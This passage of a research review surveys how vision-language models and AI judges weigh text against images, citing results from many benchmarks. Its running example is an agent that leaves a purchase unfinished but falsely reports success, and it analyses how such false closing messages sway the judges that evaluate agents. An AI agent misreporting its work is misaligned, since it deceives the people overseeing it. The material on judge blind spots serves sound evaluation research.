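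$$\sqrt{0.6\times0.058^2+0.4\times0.02^2}\approx0.046,$$

more than twice its error with the picture alone.

The models sometimes favored the image over the text. Qwen3-VL-32B gave a clean image 70% of the weight even when it could have copied the exact position from the accompanying sentence. When the researchers removed the ruler markings, which made the image much harder to read, five models gave the image 7% of the weight or less, while the ideal was 2 to 20%.

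Xie and Alanwar's original prompt told the models to combine the two sources. When they removed that instruction, the slope rose by 0.15 to 0.18 in three of the five models they retested and barely changed in the other two. Asking a judge to consider all its evidence may therefore make it less sensitive to which evidence is good, though nobody has used this method to test that on judges.

### The dispute over which source wins

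Other researchers have asked more simply which source a model follows. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, concluded that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". They gave ten models 5,500 questions about images, each accompanied by text that was correct, wrong or irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Because the picture supports the right answer, a drop in accuracy when wrong text is added is direct evidence of harm.

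In one of the four tasks, the models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot. The added text was the page's HTML, which in the misleading cases contained a different brand's name, as a phishing site's HTML might to evade detection. The table gives results for five of the models on this task and on questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | Photo alone | Photo and wrong text | Screenshot alone | Screenshot and misleading HTML |
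|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 87.4% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 78.6% | 55.3% |

The best models at the time resisted the misleading HTML completely, while four of the six open models lost more than a quarter of their accuracy, and Molmo-7B-D lost more than half. Reading pictures well did not by itself protect a model. Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of the ten on photos alone but lost 35 points when given wrong text.

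These losses were measured with text that was always wrong, whereas real text is often right. For Qwen2-VL-7B, correct text could add at most 14.5 points on the photos, because the model already scored 85.5%. Even with that maximum gain, adding text would lower its average accuracy if more than about 29% of the texts were wrong. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figure is 74%. The share of an agent's closing messages that are false could easily exceed 29%. For example, if 60% of runs fail and the agent reports success in 80% of those, 48% of all its closing messages are false.

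Telling the models which source to focus on helped only a little. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of conflicts when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Putting the text before the image made the bias toward text worse. The bias was slightly smaller in larger language models, and further training on examples with added text reduced it.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found that some models favor images over text. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report what was in either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost much more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the picture, because they tended to name what was in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 leaned toward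 the text on two of the five datasets. Qwen2.5-VL was mostly balanced, but followed the captions on two datasets of 32-pixel images.

The task requires only reporting the requested source, not judging which source to believe, yet nearly every model did worse than with that source alone. The models had the information they needed but used the wrong part of it. Hua and colleagues could recover the object in the picture, the object in the caption, and whether the two matched from the models' internal activations. In Qwen2.5-VL they also found an attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, that promoted whichever source the question asked about. Multiplying its output by ten improved answers about both the picture and the caption on nearly all the datasets.

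### One equation for both preferences

A model may follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because the text contains stronger evidence. To separate these explanations, Barua and colleagues collected 2,765 questions for which an image and a passage support different answers. In one, the photo shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as overcast and gray. Others are about scanned documents and traffic scenes. The researchers made six versions of each image with different levels of blur, and six versions of each passage with anywhere from none to all of the words replaced. Pairing these versions gave a 6 × 6 grid of conditions.

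They presented each question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both, and measured how strongly four small open-weight models preferred one answer over the other. The question alone gives the model's prior preference, $\pi_0$. Adding only the passage shifts that preference by $e_T$, the text evidence, and adding only the image shifts it by $e_V$, the image evidence. The log-odds equation introduced earlier, $s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$, then predicts the preference with both sources. A positive $s$ means the model prefers the text's answer. The researchers fitted only the two weights, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, separately for each model and dataset. They fitted them on conditions with at most one degraded source and tested them on new questions with both sources degraded. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the models' preferences that each rule predicted.

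| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence without weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The first rule fits worst, so the models weren't simply following whichever source was clearer. The last rule, which lets the passage's influence depend on the strength of the image evidence, barely improved the fit. Barua and colleagues also tested the weights on new kinds of damage, blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages in steps, from a brand name "clearly visible" on a pair of skis to no mention of a brand. The old weights predicted these results almost as well as newly fitted ones, with $R^2$ at most 0.021 lower.

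A model can follow the text even when it gives the image more weight, as Qwen3.5 did on real-world scenes. Its average text evidence for these scenes was 4.77, and its average image evidence was 1.65 in the opposite direction. The weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, so the text contributed about 2.3 and the image about 1.2. For scanned documents, the text contributed 2.4 and the image 2.5, so they nearly canceled out.

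In every model and dataset, the text evidence on clean inputs was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, partly because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the answer from the image. Some of the gap also comes from the setup, because the researchers shrank all the images to the same number of pixels, about a fifteenth of the original for a typical document. At that size, even a slight blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5 from the image's answer to the text's.

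By design, this experiment has no correct answers. If the traffic light is green in the photo and red in the passage, the dataset does not define a true color. The $R^2$ of 0.86 measures how well the equation predicts which source a model will follow, not whether that source is right. The weights therefore can't be compared with the harm thresholds calculated earlier.

The measurements are also imprecise. The preferences are differences in average log-probability per token, which only approximate true log-odds. When the models could reason before choosing an answer, their choice matched the measured preference in 75 to 82% of cases, excluding those where swapping the order of the options changed the choice.

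### How far the equation settles the dispute

The equation helps explain the conflicting reports. Models with similar weights can prefer different sources if they differ in how well they read images, and the same model can favor text on one dataset and images on another. The equation also fits what Hua and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-VL. Barua and colleagues estimated nearly equal weights for text and images in a larger version of that model, the closest match to the one Hua's team tested. Those weights are consistent with the balanced results Hua's team found on most datasets, and weak image evidence could explain why the model followed the captions when the pictures were tiny.

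But Barua and colleagues did not test the models with the most extreme preferences, such as LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. The equation also doesn't explain why the text evidence is so strong. A model that treats any clear statement as near proof will have a large $e_T$, but its $\beta_T$ may be ordinary. One could reasonably call that blind faith in text. A judge that takes "I bought the blue desk lamp" as strong evidence of a purchase will make mistakes even if it combines that evidence with the screenshot exactly according to the equation. It needs to learn how often agents write this after a failure, and changing the general balance between text and images would be a crude substitute.

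The weights a model gives to image and text can also vary. Deng and colleagues found that the order of the two changes which one the model follows, and Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage. In the caption experiment, the right weight depends entirely on the question, since a model asked about the caption should ignore the picture. An estimate of a judge's bias therefore depends on both the order of its inputs and the prompt.

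The finding that models add up evidence is compatible with the finding that they often copy the text. Barua and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers each answer, and evidence from both the text and the image can shift that preference. But a model that gives its most likely answer will still give one answer or the other. The same may happen with numbers, because a stated value is easy to repeat, while a value halfway between the text and the picture may not be likely under either source.

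The prior, $\pi_0$, can also work against the image. Xie and Alanwar recolored objects in photographs, making bananas purple and stop signs green, and asked models what color they were. Models were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the color shown when the question said "the banana" instead of "the object." They still reported the altered color in 64 to 79% of clean photos. Naming the expected result in a judge's task might similarly make the judge slightly more likely to see it.

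### Robots that ignored a redundant instruction

The models in these experiments used both the text and the image to some degree. Xie and Alanwar also tested two policies that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In some scenes, one policy ignored the instruction completely.

In one group of tasks, the same scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies what to do. In another, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the policy can tell from the picture what it will be asked to do. The researchers then swapped the instruction for one describing a different task that was possible in the same scene.

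| Policy | Followed the new instruction, many goals per scene | Followed it, one task per layout |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% |

In the scenes where the layout alone revealed the task, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the usual task regardless of the instruction. It succeeded almost every time with a correct instruction, and just as often with gibberish. A single version of the policy trained on both groups of scenes behaved the same way, so it could follow instructions in general. But it may never have learned what the object names in these scenes mean, because it didn't need to.

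π0.5 kept using the redundant instruction, at a price. When instruction and layout conflicted, it did the new task in 28% of runs, the usual one in 30%, and neither in 42%. An unreadable instruction lowered its success rate to between 62 and 72%. Redundancy in training therefore does not settle what a model will do with a cue, and the training recipe matters too.

The researchers then tried to cause this kind of neglect on purpose. They retrained the base version of OpenVLA on scenes with many goals, with a square painted on every training image. The square's color identified the task, which made the instruction redundant. This redundancy was not enough to make the policy neglect the instruction. It followed swapped instructions in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the square. The base model could already interpret instructions, so the square could add little, much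 as in the competition between encoders that Huang and colleagues analyzed.

A judge could develop the same blind spot if the closing message and the final screenshot agree in nearly all its training runs. The neglect would show up only when the two disagree, which is when a judge is most needed.

### How well leading models read images now

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, and models have become better at reading images since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with images. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of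 each question, the average fell to 85.8%.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports less favorable results. The best of eight models correctly answered only 65.6% of its 2,876 visual questions within three tries, though people can answer them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers built the benchmark from questions that at least one recent model had gotten wrong, so its error rates are probably higher than on ordinary pictures. How reliably models appear to read images therefore depends heavily on the questions.

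Inconsistent reading can flip a judge's verdicts even when its average accuracy is high. Better reading should also change which source the judge follows when the two conflict, even if the weights stay the same. In Qwen3.5's results on real-world scenes, the average image evidence would have had to rise from 1.65 to about 3.1 to outweigh the text. A judge with a stronger vision model would be harder to fool with a false closing message, but it would also be more likely to trust a clear screenshot taken before the agent's last action.

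## Experiments that add or swap inputs to models and AI judges

In conflict experiments, two sources disagree and the model has to choose between them. But a judge often gets one input that is enough to answer the question and another that is redundant or irrelevant. Several studies have tested the effect of such extra inputs by adding, removing or replacing them, first in models that answer questions and then in models that judge answers.

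### Irrelevant pictures and false descriptions

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models four multiple-choice tasks that each need only one modality. In two tasks, the models had to name what a picture showed, and the researchers added either unrelated scientific facts or a description that falsely linked the picture to a wrong answer. In the other two, the models answered written questions, and the researchers attached random pixels, a blank canvas or an unrelated photograph. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on one task of each kind.

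| Model | Picture alone | Picture and unrelated facts | Picture and false description | Question and black canvas | Question and unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0% | 87.1% | 13.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| InternVL2-2B | 91.9% | 88.6% | 25.5% | 45.2% | 36.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3% | 93.4% | 43.5% | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 98.4% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
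| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.3% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 85.7% |

On this picture task, the false description lowered accuracy in all 15 models, by 2 to 78 points, while unrelated facts usually lowered it by less than 5. On the written questions, every model did worse with an unrelated photograph than with a black canvas, by an average of 4.5 points. The researchers never asked these questions without any picture, so it's unknown from this study whether a black canvas also lowers accuracy.

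On the same written questions, three models scored 11 to 17 points lower with unrelated screenshots of phone apps than with random pixels. This drop was about twice as large as the drop with photographs. One possible reason is that screenshots are full of text, which a model may treat as part of the question. A judge that reads dozens of screenshots from a long run will see many that are unrelated to the requirement it is checking.

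Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy in all four models tested, both with and without the interference. The prompt told the models to consider what the picture showed, what the question asked and whether anything was misleading. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score with the false description fell from 43.5% to 28.9%. R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning, scored 84.7% on the second picture task with false descriptions, compared with 97.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. In its written reasoning, R1-OneVision-7B often treated the irrelevant input as evidence. These are small models that reason poorly by current standards, and the results for reasoning are more favorable in tests on judges.

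To remedy this, Cai and colleagues trained the models further on clean and disturbed versions of the same question, penalizing them for answering the two differently. They also added noise to the model's internal representation of the input it didn't need. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with false descriptions rose from 43.5% to 98.7%.

That test used the same task and the same kind of interference as the training, so results on new material are more informative. On food pictures absent from training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with false descriptions rose from 31% to 69% after training, still far below the 92% it reached without them. The accuracy drop that unrelated screenshots caused in Qwen2.5-VL-7B shrank from 16.6 points to 0.2, though the training included no such screenshots.

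The training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions about images from 63.8% to 66.8%, so it did not teach the model to ignore pictures in general. A variant of the training that also added noise to inputs the model needed lowered this accuracy to 61.5%. The remedy therefore requires knowing which input is irrelevant, at least during training.

### The same facts in three forms

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) removed most of the difficulty of reading pictures. They gave four small models simple facts, such as "Erin is friendly", as written sentences, recorded speech or labeled diagrams. The rules were always in text, and the models had to apply them to the facts. For example, if a rule says that friendly people are purple, the model should conclude that Erin is purple. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

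In one condition, a single modality held the decisive fact and the others held only irrelevant ones. Average accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 94.5% when all the facts were in text and 65.3% when all were in diagrams. The average was low partly because the decisive fact was in speech or a diagram in two-thirds of the trials, and the models handled those less well than text. But even when the decisive fact was in text, accuracy was only 80.2%, so moving the irrelevant facts from text into speech and diagrams lowered accuracy by 14 points.

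The table compares this result with four other arrangements.

| What changes when speech and diagrams join the text | Text only | All three |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat the decisive fact | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| They add other facts that also prove the answer | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| They add earlier steps that lead to the decisive fact | 96.0% | 83.2% |
| They take over the irrelevant facts | 94.5% | 80.2% |
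| They take over two of the three necessary facts | 94.6% | 52.0% |

The first row clearly shows harm from redundant inputs, mainly in two of the four models. Baichuan fell from 95.9% to 84.8% and Phi-4 from 96.6% to 84.1%, while the other two barely changed. On IsoBench, a separate set of problems available as both text and images, the four models averaged 66.2% with text alone and 63.6% with both.

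In the last row, the models had trouble combining facts from different modalities. Weak reading of diagrams can't explain the drop, because the models scored 73.2% when all three facts were in diagrams. A judge often has to combine modalities, for example when the user's price limit is in the task, the actual price is in the screenshot and the final click is in the action log.

The models answered almost perfectly when asked only which facts they had received. Wang and colleagues therefore used one prompt to have the model list all the facts and a second to give it the rules and the question, which substantially improved accuracy. Accuracy also improved substantially when they made attention more even in the first four layers of one model, which suggests that the uneven weighting of modalities begins early in processing.

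### Phone agents with and without screenshots

In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether screenshots help an agent that already has a text outline of the screen. The agent ran on GPT-4o or o4-mini and attempted 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps.

| Model | Successes with outline only | Successes with outline and screenshots | Average model cost of a successful run |
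|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 75 | 24 of 75 | $0.09 → $2.46 |
| o4-mini | 22 of 75 | 25 of 75 | $0.008 → $0.19 |

The screenshots did not hurt, but the gain was small enough to be chance. Even if they turned four failures into successes and no successes into failures, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight by chance alone. The screenshots also raised costs about 25-fold.

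The agent's software limited how much screenshots could help. In almost a third of runs, it could not retrieve a usable outline from the app. The agent needed that outline to act, so a screenshot could show it a button that it had no way to press. A judge only has to see what happened, so it might benefit more from screenshots in these apps. Where the agent could act, screenshots seem to have helped somewhat. Failures caused by wrong predictions about what to do next fell from 10 to 7 with GPT-4o and from 7 to 3 with o4-mini. But o4-mini ran out of its ten allowed steps seven times with screenshots and three times without.

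### Distraction, neglect and deference

A judge can misuse its inputs in three ways. Distraction occurs when an input the task doesn't require changes the verdict. Neglect occurs when an input the task does require doesn't affect the verdict. Deference occurs when the judge accepts a claim in the work it is judging despite having read the evidence against that claim.

Suppose a judge is reviewing the lamp run, where the agent left the lamp in the cart. The judge is distracted if an unrelated screenshot from earlier in the run changes its verdict. It is probably neglecting the final screenshot if its verdict stays the same when a black rectangle or a page from another shop replaces that screenshot. It is deferring to the agent if it can report that the lamp is still in the cart but accepts the agent's claim that "I bought the blue desk lamp".

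Neglect and deference can produce the same wrong verdict, but the direct questions described earlier help distinguish them. Neglect can also hide distraction, because a judge that ignores its screenshots can't be distracted by them.

### Which changes move a judge's score

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of answers to questions about images. The researchers wrote the questions so that answering them required the image. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored the same answer again after the researchers changed the question, the image or both. They tested nine kinds of change on 1,804 samples, about 200 for each kind.

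Some changes should lower the score, such as replacing the image with an unrelated one. For these, Lee and colleagues calculate Bias-Deviation (BD), which measures how far the score falls as a share of the largest possible fall. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat y$ the new one, BD is the average of

$$\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1},$$

leaving out answers that already had the lowest score. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 0.5.

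Other changes should make no difference, such as adding a detailed caption of the image to the question. For these, the measure is Bias-Conformity (BC), the average of

$$1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}.$$

An unchanged score gives 1, and a change from 9 to 8 gives 0.875. Higher is better on both measures. The table shows results for some of the judges and the average for all of them.

| Judge | Image blacked out (BD) | Image swapped (BD) | Redundant caption (BC) | Unrelated image added to a text question (BC) |
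|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Judges often neglected the image. Replacing it with a black image lowered scores by only 29% of the possible amount on average, even though the judges could no longer check what the answer said about the picture. An unrelated image lowered scores by 52%, so judges were better at noticing a mismatched image than a missing one. They almost always noticed an unrelated question, with an average BD of 0.98.

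Leading models of similar age differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro reacted strongly to both the black image and the swapped one, but GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to either. Reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's BD for the black image from 0.54 to 0.68, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.34 to 0.18. Steadiness alone is a poor goal. Of the two LLaVA-Critic models, which were trained specifically to judge, the larger one's scores moved less after harmless changes, but it also reacted less to a swapped image.

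GPT-4.1 mini is an extreme example. Adding an unrelated image to text questions hardly changed its scores, but replacing the picture with a black image in questions about pictures hardly changed them either. A judge that ignored every image would show the same pattern.

Much of the apparent distraction from captions could be ordinary variation, because a judge's scores vary even when its input stays the same. Across three runs, the average variance was 0.8, so two scores for the same input would typically differ by about one point. For an answer that first scored 8, a one-point change gives a BC of 0.86, which is the average result for redundant captions. LLaVA-Critic-7B is an exception. Its scores did not vary between runs, but its BC with captions was only 0.82, so the captions must have changed its scores.

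Even a real change in score is evidence only that the judge was disturbed, not that it became less accurate. The benchmark measures how far a score moves from the judge's first score, and it has no human score to show which of the two is better. A caption could help a judge with poor vision notice an error it had missed, and the correction would count against the judge under BC.

A judge might also have assumed that a black image had failed to load and scored the answer leniently. Lee and colleagues checked this by letting three judges reply "N/A" when they lacked evidence, and the judges did so for 6.5 to 26% of samples. When they did score samples with missing inputs, their scores fell even less than in the original test, so forcing them to give a score had not caused them to neglect the inputs.

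The researchers also tried two prompt changes. One told the judge to check the question, the image and the answer, and the other guided it through inspecting each one separately. The table shows the average of BD and BC across all nine changes.

| Judge | Original prompt | Told to check every input | Guided through each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
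| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Telling LLaVA-Critic-7B to check everything made it perform worse, and guiding it through the inputs barely helped. Both prompts improved the more capable judges, but by less than 0.07. Developers should therefore test such an instruction on the judge they plan to use before adopting it.

### More informative answers that are wrong

To measure the preference for informative answers mentioned earlier, Zou and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by whether people preferred the more informative one, meaning the more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. GPT-4o decided which answer was more informative without seeing the image. When people preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When they preferred the less informative one, usually because the other was wrong, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. Difficulty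 alone would have lowered agreement only to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the extra detail was pulling the judge toward the wrong answer.

The benchmark partly hid this problem because only 32% of its pairs were of the second kind. With equal numbers of both kinds, the judges' accuracy fell from over 65% to around 55%. A developer who tests a judge mostly on runs with truthful closing messages could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

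The judge's instructions may contribute to this preference, because common judging prompts list depth and detail as criteria along with accuracy. But the people who compared the answers had the same instructions and still preferred the accurate answer. A preference for longer answers explains only part of the gap between GPT-4o's two scores, which shrank from 59 points to 45 when Zou and colleagues selected pairs of similar length.

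Their remedy, comparing both answers with a corrected reference, raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy on this benchmark from 66.5% to 75.8%. When the more informative answer was wrong, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. Models with weak vision gained less because they couldn't correct the answers reliably. In a timing test on another model, the extra step almost doubled the time per judgment.

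Two simpler versions did not help GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 65.8% when it first wrote a caption of the image, and 65.1% when it first answered the question itself and used that answer as the reference. The second version improved its score on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, but also made GPT-4o reject true details that its own answer had left out.

In *Compose and Fuse*, listing the facts first worked well, probably because each diagram contained only a few. A photograph contains far more than a caption can cover, so it helps to specify which claims the judge needs to check.

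### Correct perception, wrong verdict

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured deference more directly. They took correct answers to questions about images and changed only a visual detail, such as a color, a count or an object's position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. The judge had to prefer the original answer to the altered one. They also asked the judge a direct question about the image to check whether it could see the detail.

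| Judge | Chose correctly | Wrong, and misread the image | Wrong, but read the image correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after the new training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In the first two judges, more than half of the errors came after a correct reading of the image, so many would remain even with better vision. This share is approximate because a model that reads a detail correctly when asked about it may still miss it while comparing two long answers.

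Ordinary judges recognized the original answer more than 80% of the time when the altered answer contained faulty reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can reject a badly reasoned answer without looking at the image, so a test built from obviously poor answers can overstate how well the judge checks images.

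Park and colleagues used the same contrast for training. For each question, they created one answer with a visual error and another with both visual and reasoning errors. They used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for ranking the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second and the one with both errors last. This reduced the share of cases in which Flex-Judge read the image correctly but preferred the wrong answer, from 14.1% to 7.6%.

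The altered answers in the test were of the same general kind as those in the training data, but an agent's false closing message can be wrong in other ways. For example, "I bought the blue desk lamp" may describe the lamp correctly and be wrong only about the purchase. Training a judge of agents this way would require pairs of runs that end with the same confident message but differ in whether the last step worked.

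## Tests that take inputs away from judges of computer-use agents

A judge of an agent's run gets more input than a judge of a single answer about a picture, and much of it is redundant. In the lamp run, the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the action log all point to an unfinished purchase. Several groups have removed such inputs from working judges and compared the verdicts with human labels.

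### A screenshot, a tree, or both

AgentRewardBench, the first benchmark for judges of web agents, contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it caused unwanted side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. A second expert reviewed one agent's runs on one set of tasks and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time.

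Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, for their four-way ablation. The table shows how well it recognized successful runs. They published the precision and recall, and the other columns are calculated from those figures, which are consistent with 295 successes among the 1,106 runs in the test set.

| Added input | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted (of 295) | Failures accepted (of 811) | Accuracy | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
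|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 218 | 141 | 80.3% | 1.58 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 231 | 127 | 82.7% | 1.79 |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 254 | 159 | 81.9% | 1.94 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 241 | 147 | 81.8% | 1.81 |

Adding the tree to the screenshot seems mostly to have made the judge more lenient. The judge accepted 10 more successes and 20 more failures, so recall rose and precision fell. F1 (70.8% to 70.6%) and sensitivity, the judge's ability to tell successes from failures, hardly changed. Lù and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the drop in precision, that more information distracts the judge.

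The drop could also be chance. Each precision figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Comparisons on the same runs have a smaller standard error, but its size depends on how many verdicts changed, which the study does not report. If 6 to 9% changed, as happens when other judges run twice on the same input, the standard error of the drop would be 8 to 10 runs for accuracy and about 1.2 to 1.5 points for precision. The observed drops were 10 runs in accuracy and 2.4 points in precision. Several agents attempted each task, so the runs are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

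Other differences in the table are less likely to be due to chance. Giving a screenshot to a judge that had neither input corrected a net 27 verdicts, about three standard errors on the same assumption. Giving it the tree alone raised recall by 12 points, far more than chance would explain, but also led it to accept 18 more failures as successes. Either input is therefore probably better than none, but this test can't show whether adding the second one does harm.

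Lù and colleagues ran three larger judges with the tree or the screenshot, but never with both. As with GPT-4o mini, F1 was one to two points higher with the tree for all three. The judge that can read the final screenshot as an image or as a caption had nearly the same precision with the image (67.6%) as with the caption (67.7%). On tasks chosen because they need vision, its precision was higher with the image (61.2%) than with the caption (56.0%).

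### The screenshot that hid the loops

The same judge also assessed whether the agent had repeated itself, and the inputs clearly harmed its judgments on this question. The published figures are consistent with 584 repetitive runs.

| Added input | Repetitive runs flagged (of 584) | Other runs flagged (of 522) | Recall | Accuracy | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 345 | 97 | 59.1% | 69.6% | 1.12 |
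| Tree | 271 | 74 | 46.4% | 65.0% | 0.98 |
| Screenshot | 108 | 9 | 18.5% | 56.1% | 1.22 |
| Both | 98 | 8 | 16.8% | 55.3% | 1.20 |

The judge got 158 more runs wrong with both inputs than with neither. Even if half of all its verdicts had changed, this difference would be more than six standard errors. The judge always had the action log, which contains the evidence of a loop. A picture of the final page shows almost nothing about whether the agent clicked the same button repeatedly.

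But the sensitivity column hardly changes. With a screenshot, the judge missed far more loops but also raised far fewer false alarms, so the main change was in its cutoff. Its answers about side effects followed the same pattern. Recall fell from 76.4% with neither input to 31.9% with both, while precision stayed near 7%. A tidy final page may have raised this judge's cutoff for reporting that something had gone wrong.

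If so, the problem is easy to fix. A developer could keep the screenshot, ask the judge to rate how repetitive the run was, and then choose the cutoff on labeled examples. Nobody has tried this on these runs, and the whole pattern comes from one small model that is now about two years old.

### More screenshots, fewer screenshots

OSReward (2026) is a much broader test, with 1,019 human-labeled runs from websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Sun and colleagues ran 27 judges on these runs. By default, each judge receives the last five screenshots, plus the agent's reasoning and actions from every step. For the ablations, the researchers reran twelve of the judges with one part of the input changed.

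| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing changed, judge sampled again | almost none | 6–9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that visual inputs have little effect on the verdict. They also varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen in five judges, and each judge's accuracy varied by two or three points without a trend. But neither the main results nor the appendix includes a judge with no screenshots, so the study shows only that screenshots beyond the first hardly matter. Accuracy would stay just as flat whether a judge got everything it needed from the last screenshot or ignored all of them.

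The flat line is mildly reassuring about harm, since adding fifteen screenshots, many presumably irrelevant to the result, did not make these judges noticeably worse.

The 5–7% flip rate comes from judges that always chose the most likely next word, and the 6–9% rate from judges that chose partly at random. Rerunning a judge of the first kind on an unchanged input would probably flip fewer verdicts, so some of the 5–7% is likely a real response to the different pictures, though one that doesn't make the judge better or worse on average.

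Larger inputs can make a judge less accurate. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL read a phone agent's raw screenshots and actions in one pass. It accepted every successful run, but also so many failed ones that its precision was only 48%. The researchers attribute this to the length of the input, but their comparison also removed a written analysis of each step, so length may not be the whole explanation.

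### The agent's text is useful and misleading

Removing all the agent's text hurt judging far more than any change to the screenshots. The loss was several times larger on websites, where Sun and colleagues note that the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed. Some of the loss may come from tasks that ask a question, because the judge's instructions require the agent to state the answer explicitly, and a judge that can't read the agent's output may be unable to check this.

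Counting the verdicts that changed is more informative than comparing average accuracy. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so the two columns of the table together give the number of changes in each direction. Per 1,000 runs, removing all the text changed about 150 verdicts from right to wrong and about 77 from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning changed about 67 from right to wrong and 49 from wrong to right. Some of these changes are noise, but the agent's reasoning seems to have misled judges nearly as often as it helped them. For any one judge, a net loss of 1.8 points is less than two standard errors. The average over twelve judges is more reliable, but less so than if their errors were independent, since they read the same runs and tend to fail on the same ones.

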